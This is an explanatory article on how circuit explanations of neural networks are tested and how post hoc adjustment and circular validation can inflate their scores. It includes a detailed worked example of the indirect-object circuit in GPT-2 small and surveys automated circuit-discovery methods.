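# Validating circuit explanations of neural networks against post hoc adjustment

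## What a circuit explanation claims and where it can be adjusted

A circuit explanation is a claim that a small set of a neural network's parts produces one of the network's behaviours. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network's internal computations produce its outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights automatically, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the network follows. They have proposed circuits for behaviours as narrow as comparing two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Their usual evidence comes from switching off parts of the network and measuring how the behaviour changes. Researchers can easily make this evidence look better than it is, often without meaning to, because the same person tends to choose the parts, the way of switching them off and the passing score after seeing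 earlier results.

### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one. That list, as it changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: at each position a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of the information there. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position on its own. Heads and MLPs both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing, so for every layer

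stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a token's stream equals its initial numbers plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the field because it lets researchers split a result into contributions from individual parts. But each part computes its output from what earlier parts added, so removing an early part also changes what later ones contribute. The model then turns the final stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable as the next token.

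A researcher looking for a circuit has to decide what counts as a component. A component is any part of the network that one can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The components are the nodes of a graph, and the routes by which one component's output reaches another are its edges. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of these components and connections, that is claimed to produce the behaviour. The rest of the network is the complement. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of this kind for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Even without MLPs or connections, those 144 heads have 2^144 subsets, roughly 2 × 10^43. Researchers cannot test them all, so they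 use earlier results to guide their search.

### Switching components off

To find out whether a component matters, a researcher ablates it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) during a run of the model to remove the information it carries. For the prompt "The capital of France is", zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, such as the same sentence with many different countries. Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching, uses the component's activation from another input, such as "The capital of Italy is".

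The substitutes remove different information. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. Mean ablation deletes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. In the example, a component loses the information that the country is France but keeps the information that a city name is due. A circuit therefore has to include the components that supply the second fact under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that no circuit is best for a set of prompts until someone has also specified the ablation and the metric.

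### The two basic tests

To test sufficiency, researchers ablate the complement and check that the circuit alone still produces the behaviour. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies both tests to 75 circuits from language models of several sizes. With the complement ablated, 73 circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With the circuit ablated, accuracy was zero for 69 of them and at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six.

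Either the sufficiency test or the necessity test is easy to pass alone. The entire network is sufficient because it leaves no components out. A single early component that all of the model's language processing depends on would pass the necessity test for almost any behaviour without explaining it. But Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

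Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can go on giving the right answer while its margin shrinks. Many studies use the logit difference instead: the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Paris minus Rome. The circuit's score is then the share of logit difference recovered:

share recovered = (logit difference with the complement ablated ÷ logit difference of the full model) × 100%

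If the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.5, the circuit recovers 87.5% of the difference. A value below zero means the circuit gives the wrong token the higher logit. A value above 100% means the circuit favours the correct token more strongly than the model does, which is also a failure to reproduce the model. The circuit may be leaving out components that push against the correct token.

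This fraction can be averaged over prompts in more than one way. Suppose the figures above are averages over two prompts. On one prompt the full model's logit difference is 6.0 and the circuit's is 4.5, or 75%. On the other they are 2.0 and 2.5, or 125%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 87.5%. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives a perfect 100%, even though the circuit does not match the full model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues raise this point about the order of calculation.

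Other studies subtract a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the metric with every component ablated and subtracts that value from both the numerator and the denominator. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 1.0, the circuit in the example would score 2.5 ÷ 3.0, or about 83%. Both formulas are valid, but a reader needs to know which one produced each percentage to compare them.

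### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria that go beyond a single score. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run with its complement ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. They measure it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which is 0.5 in the example. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit often counts as faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient.)

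A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the behaviour. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit but half of the explanation. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues remove the same components from the circuit C and from the full model M and compare the results. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. In the example, if K is the whole circuit the researcher found, nothing remains of that circuit, but the model still performs the task through the other one, so the gap is large. This case, K = C, amounts to the necessity test, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses it alone as its completeness score,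 with 0 as the ideal. The full criterion is far more demanding. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

A circuit is minimal if it needs every component in it. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components in the circuit C such that ablating v along with K gives a very different F from ablating K alone, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The test includes K because circuits can be redundant. If a circuit contains two twin subcircuits that do the same job, removing a component from one changes nothing unless the other is also removed.

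Searching more thoroughly over K makes the completeness test harder to pass but the minimality test easier. A single counterexample K refutes completeness, so a circuit can look complete because the search was weak. Minimality requires only one suitable K to justify keeping a component, so an extensive search can make a circuit look better on this criterion.

"Minimal" also has weaker and stronger senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that a circuit may break when any single component is removed, yet remain valid when several are removed together. For example, if one head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2.0, removing either changes the difference by 2.0, but removing both leaves it unchanged. In the strongest sense, cardinal minimality, no smaller valid circuit exists.

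### Discovery, validation and the choices in between

All these scores evaluate a circuit that has already been chosen, but their value as evidence depends on how the researcher chose it. In discovery, the researcher searches for the circuit using a discovery set of inputs. In validation, the researcher tests the finished claim, and should do so on a held-out set that stays unseen until the circuit is fixed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for the circuits behind the concept of animacy, divides its data into a discovery and a validation part. Such a split protects the result only if the researcher makes no choices based on the held-out part. Using that part to choose the circuit's size, for instance, would make it discovery data.

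Post hoc adjustment means changing the circuit, the test or the claim after seeing the results, then offering those results as support. Circular validation means testing a circuit with the same data and the same kind of ablation used to select it. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) list this kind of circularity among the limitations of their own method in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. In other sciences, the problem is called circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to select variables and then to draw statistical inferences from them.

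Scoring a circuit on the same prompts used to select its components inflates the score. A researcher might measure the effect of each of 144 heads on 50 prompts and keep the 20 with the largest effects. Each measurement mixes the head's real effect with accidents of those 50 prompts, so the top heads rank highly partly by luck. Scoring them on the same prompts counts that luck again, as evidence. Fresh prompts remove this bias, but they don't remove artefacts of the ablation. If a head looks important only because zero ablation pushes the model into a state it never otherwise enters, the head will look just as important on new prompts. Testing with a different ablation guards against that error.

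A researcher can adjust more than the list of components. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned about hypotheses with no stated null outcome and about "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology for decisions that an analyst could reasonably make either way. A circuit study involves at least six such decisions.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
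| Prompts | one sentence template | many templates |
| Size of component | attention heads | single neurons |
| Threshold for keeping a component | 1% of the logit difference | 5% of the logit difference |
| Ablation | mean | resample |
| Metric | logit difference | accuracy |
| Results reported | every task | the tasks where the circuit does well |

Any of these options except the second one in the last row would be unremarkable in a methods section. Together they allow 2^6 = 64 tests of what is nominally one claim. If a worthless circuit had an independent 5% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. The true figure would be lower because real variants share a model and much of their data, so their results are not independent. No one knows whether 5% is the right rate for circuits. Still, a researcher who can keep trying variants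 until one gives a favourable result is more likely to get one than a researcher who runs a single test.

Assuming two options per choice also underestimates the number of possible combinations. Miller and colleagues divide the ablation alone into six further choices, including whether to ablate components or connections and at which token positions. They found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. The choice of ablation can also determine the result. Some circuits built with one ablation in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) scored zero under another.

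In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the false result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem. When several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set of candidates, which is enormous for circuits.

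These adjustments don't require bad faith. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months until they no longer know which came first. The same can easily happen in a circuit study when researchers try a threshold, look at the score, drop two heads and look again.

### Revising a circuit and confirming it

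Revising a circuit explanation is a normal part of science, and a researcher ought to do it when an ablation fails to break the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did so when they found backup heads after ablating the main ones, and they told their readers how it happened. But the results that prompted a revision cannot also confirm it, because a hypothesis built to fit a result will fit it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

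Psychologists call the undisclosed form HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the classic case, in which a researcher fits a theory to an interesting exploratory finding and reports both as if the theory had come first. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) distinguishes this from the open form, in which researchers state that the hypothesis came after the data. Disclosure lets readers discount the result properly, but the result is still not a test of the hypothesis.

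The same work also defends retrieving an old hypothesis from the published literature after seeing the results. It argues that readers can judge how well the data test that hypothesis without knowing when the researcher thought of it. That seems right when the data did not influence the hypothesis. The defense will seldom apply to a newly discovered circuit, because the list of components is usually derived from the same data.

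Any data used to revise a circuit becomes discovery data. If a circuit recovers 70% of the logit difference, and a researcher adds three heads and gets 90% on the same prompts, the 90% measures how well the new circuit fits those prompts. To test the new circuit, the researcher has to score it on prompts that played no part in the revision.

### What relying on a circuit involves

These distinctions matter most to people who want to use a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they support prediction and manipulation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) says that drawing safety guarantees from interpretability requires a procedure for checking that the explanation is faithful.

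If an engineer disables a circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour will continue if the circuit omits a parallel route, and disabling components included by chance may damage something unrelated. An analyst who uses the circuit to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs faces the same errors, and may not discover them until a prediction fails. Barez and colleagues point out that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model may not transfer to another.

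## A worked example: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, left an unusually open record of how they found their circuit in GPT-2 small. They studied indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the person who receives the drink. A simple way to get this right is to collect the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In 2022 the team claimed that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. Before arriving at that claim, they changed the ablation, the list of heads and the wording, in some cases because an experiment had surprised them.

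### The choice of task

The researchers picked the task largely because it looked tractable. They call this "streetlight interpretability", meaning a search where the light is good, and they suspect that most behaviours of language models come from many small, scattered contributions. The choice was reasonable for a first attempt on a real language model, but finding a circuit here is weak evidence about how often such circuits exist. To learn that, researchers would have to choose behaviours by a rule that doesn't depend on how easy they look, and count the failures.

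Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, each usable with the two names in either order. They filled these with names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Over 100,000 prompts, the model's average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The team averaged nearly every result over all the templates. They acknowledge that GPT-2 small may use a slightly different circuit for each template, because the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 40%, and they have no good explanation for this.

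### Path patching

To search for the circuit, the team needed a version of each prompt on which the task has no answer. They replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the template's grammar, and a name is still a likely next word, but no name repeats, so neither of the first two is clearly the right answer.

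Ordinary resample ablation with these prompts lets the change to a head spread through the whole network. If the logit difference falls, the head may have acted on the output directly or only through some later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the matching ABC prompt and record every head's output there too.
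3. Run the original prompt again, with the head under study (the sender) set to its ABC output and all other heads held at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which is either the final residual stream or one of the inputs of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver, which takes the value recorded in step 3. Everything after the receiver runs normally.

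The change in logit difference between the first run and the last measures how much the sender affects the receiver. Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through another head. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The search for the circuit began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards, with the heads found at each stage becoming the receivers for the next. This makes the search manageable, but a mistake at an early stage carries over into later stages. The search also misses any head that does nothing while the rest of the model is intact.

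### From the logits backwards

At the first stage, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for this stage, but took the few heads whose effects were plainly larger than the rest.

The first three attend mostly to "Mary", and the team guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The rate was above 95% for all three, against less than 20% for an average head. The team called them Name Mover Heads. The other two heads lower the score of the name they attend to, so the team called them Negative Name Mover Heads. The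 researchers speculated that these help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The researchers next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Where a head attends depends on how well the query at its current position matches the key at each position it can look at. The value is the information it then brings over. The researchers patched only the queries, reasoning that the values seem to copy the input and that the keys probably hold little about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. This reasoning is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a clear effect through the queries. When the researchers patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The four are therefore called the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

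S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first stood. The team built prompts that reversed or scrambled each signal, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it is unrelated to the prompt. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, which no one would have expected from the three-step procedure.

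Going back another step, the team patched the values of the S-Inhibition Heads and found four heads that act at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called Duplicate Token Heads, attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, a pattern already known from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting B after A B … A. Induction heads need earlier heads that mark each word with the word before it, and path patching found two of these, 2.2 and 4.11.

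The team also tested these six heads outside the task. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token, 5.5 and 6.9 were in the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were in the top three for attending to duplicates. The team had not used these sequences to select the heads, so the results support its account of what the heads generally do, though not of what they do in this circuit. The researchers say they skipped further checks on the weights for lack of time.

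Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, were included because they affect the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads, but they fit their classes less well. Head 5.8 gives the expected word less than a tenth of its attention. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random-token test for duplicates, so the researchers inspected its attention patterns on web text and saw that it does attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. They called all three heads "fuzzy" members of their classes. For 0.10, they had replaced a test the head failed with a looser one. They could have settled whether it belonged in its class by turning the web-text observation into a score, computing it for all 144 heads on new text, and checking whether 0.10 came near the top.

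With eight backup heads, which the team found by a different route, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | mark the word with the name before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | signal the same by way of the marked word |
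| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last word | take over when the Name Movers fail |

Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A prompt of about 16 tokens has some 2,300 such pairs, and the circuit includes each head only at the positions where it is supposed to act. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Both percentages are correct, but the first makes the explanation sound far more compact.

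The number of heads listed differs by two between versions of the work. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, and their 2022 workshop version both give 28 heads in seven classes. The full paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy may not matter for a general account of the circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed this circuit through training and across model sizes, and found that the algorithm often stays the same while the individual heads change. But somebody who wants to disable the circuit in one particular model needs the right list.

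### Changing the reference prompts

The team changed the reference set for its mean ablation during the project. At first they averaged over the task's own prompts, one template at a time. Under this ablation the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads hardly seemed to matter, although the proposed procedure depends on them. The researchers found that, because every prompt in the task repeats a name, the average activation still contained the information that some name had occurred twice, though not which one, and that this was enough to help with the task. The ABC prompts repeat no name, so averaging over them removes this information as well.

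This is a good reason for the change, and it does not depend on the circuit's score. Still, the team examined the averages after an ablation failed to produce the effect they expected from their explanation. If the heads had looked important the first time, the team might not have noticed the flaw.

The team could have tested this diagnosis on new templates. If it is correct, switching from the old averages to the new ones should greatly increase the measured effect of heads that detect or pass on the repetition, but should change it little for heads that are not involved in either. A general rise across all heads would have suggested that the new ablation is simply more damaging.

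### The backup heads

Every class in the circuit contains several similar heads, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any. They ablated all three Name Movers, the heads thought to write the answer, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the Name Movers still ablated, heads that had contributed little before now had the largest direct effects on the output. Head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers, now promoted the correct name.

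Wang and colleagues kept eight of the heads that had compensated for the removal of the Name Movers. These were the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble the Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second. The researchers report that the exact selection makes no significant difference to the circuit's behaviour, but they give no figures.

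The surprising result was a good reason to revise the circuit, but the new heads still needed their own test. This would mean fixing the list of eight and repeating the experiment on templates the team had not used, to see whether the same heads rank highest. Ablating all eleven heads together in the full model would be a stricter test. If the behaviour survived that, there would be more backups to find.

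The team guessed that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. In *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a later online discussion, one contributor recalls that GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, was trained without dropout, and another passes on a remark that it seems to have some backup heads anyway. Both reports are second-hand, but if they are right, dropout cannot be the whole cause.

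Part of the effect has a more mechanical explanation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that suppress a token when earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the text. Removing the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so these heads suppress it less, which offsets part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes some of the backup behaviour to this mechanism. It also studies self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one, across the whole range of text used in training. That answered the original team's open question of whether the effect occurs outside their one task.

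### The MLPs

All of the circuit's named components are attention heads. The researchers explained that the task requires moving a name from one position to another, which only heads can do. They also ablated each MLP layer on its own. Ablating the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, but ablating any of the others had little effect. When they ablated all eleven later layers together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task.

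Much as with the Name Movers, ablating the eleven later MLPs one at a time gave the wrong impression of what the group does. The team added eight heads to the circuit after the Name Movers result, but reported the MLP result in an appendix and noted that it needed more work. The MLPs were left intact in every test of the circuit, so the tests support a claim about 26 heads plus all twelve MLP layers.

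Mean ablation keeps whatever a layer contributes equally to every prompt, so the collapse suggests that the later MLPs contribute something specific to each prompt, not just general processing that the heads need but that has nothing to do with names. However, ablating eleven layers at once might also push the model into a state that it never normally enters. Researchers could separate these possibilities by swapping MLP outputs between prompts that the three-step procedure treats as equivalent and checking whether the logit difference holds up. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, lists the role of the MLPs as a broad and hard open problem. He also lists a team member's suggestion that GPT-Neo does the same task through a combination of MLPs, in which case a search confined to heads would miss most of the mechanism there.

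### How the circuit did in its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by mean-ablating everything outside its 26 heads except the MLPs, using the ABC averages. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. In an appendix table, however, the logit difference for the complete circuit, before any removals, is 2.62, or 74% of the full model's. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different sample of prompts or an earlier version of the circuit.

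The team also scored a simpler circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1. They call this comparable to the 26-head circuit's result, but it is a closer match with half the heads, so faithfulness alone would favor the smaller circuit. This is probably because the omitted heads push the logit difference in both directions, so the effects of leaving out negative and backup heads together can cancel out. Removing just the two Negative Name Movers from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the full model's.

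The argument for the larger circuit therefore rests on completeness. The team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They chose the heads to remove in three ways:

- ten random subsets of the circuit
- one whole class at a time, such as all the Name Movers
- sets built up one head at a time by a greedy search for the largest disagreement

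The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. The 13-head circuit did not, because the full model kept working after removals that broke the small circuit. This result is weaker support for the revised explanation than it appears, because one of those removals, taking out all the Name Movers, is the experiment that had led the team to the backup heads. The larger circuit still works after that removal because the researchers had added the backup heads to it.

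The greedy search came closer to an independent test because it produced mixtures of heads that no one had used to build the circuit, such as 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which span three classes. The 26-head circuit failed this test. Its disagreement with the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which was about as bad as the 13-head circuit's result. The revision had fixed the weaknesses the team knew about but not the others. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests and that they could not interpret the sets of heads that made it fail.

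For minimality, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make each head's contribution visible. Usually the rest of the head's class was enough, but some heads needed what the team calls a more careful choice. Removing each head then changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. For 9.0 and 11.9 the change was from 0.45 to 0.41, only just above that threshold. With the other two Name Movers gone, removing Name Mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. A head that is supposed to supply the answer was making the circuit slightly worse, yet it counted as necessary because the criterion ignores the direction of the change. If the team had chosen the sets by one rule fixed beforehand, and run the same search for some heads outside the circuit, readers could tell whether 1% is more than an arbitrary head would achieve.

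The names in these tests varied at random, but the sentences came from the same 15 templates that had guided the search, with none held out. Other researchers have since tested the circuit with different ablations and statistical tests, and the original team came to prefer causal scrubbing, a stricter check that swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation.

### The reviewers' objections

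The ICLR programme chairs passed on the reviewers' two main concerns, that the discussion of limitations was too thin and that some claims were overstated or poorly supported. They asked for substantial rewriting. In the conference abstract, Wang and colleagues still describe the task as one that "requires logical reasoning", a phrase that does not appear in the full paper.

One reviewer pointed out that the draft defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but its metric, the logit difference, only compares "Mary" with "John". The full model gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half goes to other words, which the metric doesn't measure. The same reviewer objected to averaging the logit difference over prompts, which can hide mismatches on individual prompts.

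The team responded by clarifying that the claim concerns the choice between the two names. The experiments had already measured this, so the narrower claim needed no new data. To support the original, broader claim, the researchers would have had to run the circuit alone on new prompts and check, for each prompt, how "Mary" ranks against the whole vocabulary.

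## Selecting the components without fitting the result

Wang and colleagues picked most of their heads by eye, taking the few whose effects stood out at each stage. Researchers have since written algorithms that make the selection repeatable and extend it to graphs with tens of thousands of connections. Each of these algorithms still requires a person to set at least one number. Someone who sets that number after seeing the circuit's score can fit the result as easily as someone who picks heads by hand.

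### Cutting one connection at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the whole network and tests each connection, or edge, in turn, working backwards from the output. It applies resample ablation, replacing the edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt, altered so that the original answer no longer fits. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, τ, ACDC removes the edge and continues the search in the reduced network. Otherwise, it restores the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit.

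The free parameter is the threshold τ, and raising it gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total, so a hundred cuts that each do 0.009 of damage all pass a threshold of 0.01 and could together do 0.9. The method is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

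Selecting components by ablation also makes a later necessity test on the same inputs circular. Uddin and colleagues, for example, discard any feature whose removal raises the loss by less than a set amount, so the features they keep have already passed the necessity test.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of cutting every edge at once. It needs two forward runs of the model, one on the original prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward run to compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss, here the negative of the task metric, changes as some value inside the network changes. For an edge from component u to component v,

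score = (output of u on the corrupted prompt − output of u on the original prompt) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

EAP scores an edge by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the loss at the original prompt. This score can be wrong when the slope changes between the original and corrupted activations. Suppose an activation z is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1 and zero otherwise. Cutting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at z = 2 is zero.

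Hanna and colleagues fix this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the original prompt. With five points in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true value of 1. (The real method blends the numerical representations of the two prompts and not a single activation.)

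Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps n of them, where n is a free parameter. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance. They also had to choose how to build a circuit from the scores, and a greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the n highest-scoring edges.

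Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Hanna and colleagues used absolute scores so that edges working against the correct answer could enter the circuit too. They note that keeping only the helpful edges would make the circuit perform better but omit components that matter because they reduce the model's performance. A researcher who chose between the two rules by the task metric would therefore pick the less complete circuit.

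Some EAP circuits are unfaithful, although the method had seemed reliable because its circuits shared many components with circuits that people had found by hand. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP, and one missing edge of that kind can make a circuit unfaithful even when the rest of it looks right. EAP-IG avoided that failure, but on indirect object identification both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's logit difference, while circuits built from actual ablation scores quickly passed 0.8.

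Tests on small networks with known circuits suggest that most errors are missed edges. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's.

### Learning which components to keep

A third approach attaches a switch, or mask, to every component and trains the switches while the network's weights stay fixed. The training minimises

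task loss + c × number of components switched on

where c is the price of keeping a component, and the main free parameter. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth stand-in to decide which way to push each one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on edges. Bhaskar and colleagues report circuits for GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods.

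Learning a mask finds small circuits because it chooses all the components together and optimises the same faithfulness score that researchers later report. The mask's low loss on the training prompts therefore shows that the optimiser worked, and researchers need other evidence that the model computes the answer as the circuit describes. By contrast, edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges without running the finished circuit, so a high faithfulness score afterwards provides at least some new evidence.

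### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs describe how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in stages:

1. Train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs using learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Run the prompt, add error terms to make up the difference between the imitation and the real MLPs, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they took on this prompt.
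3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. With everything else frozen, these contributions simply add up.
4. Keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains.

Pruning with these settings typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the two thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. Researchers also use judgement when they then group similar features and label the groups.

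Freezing the attention patterns also limits in advance what an attribution graph can contain. The graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so an attribution graph would omit the step that explains why the model chooses "Mary".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample.

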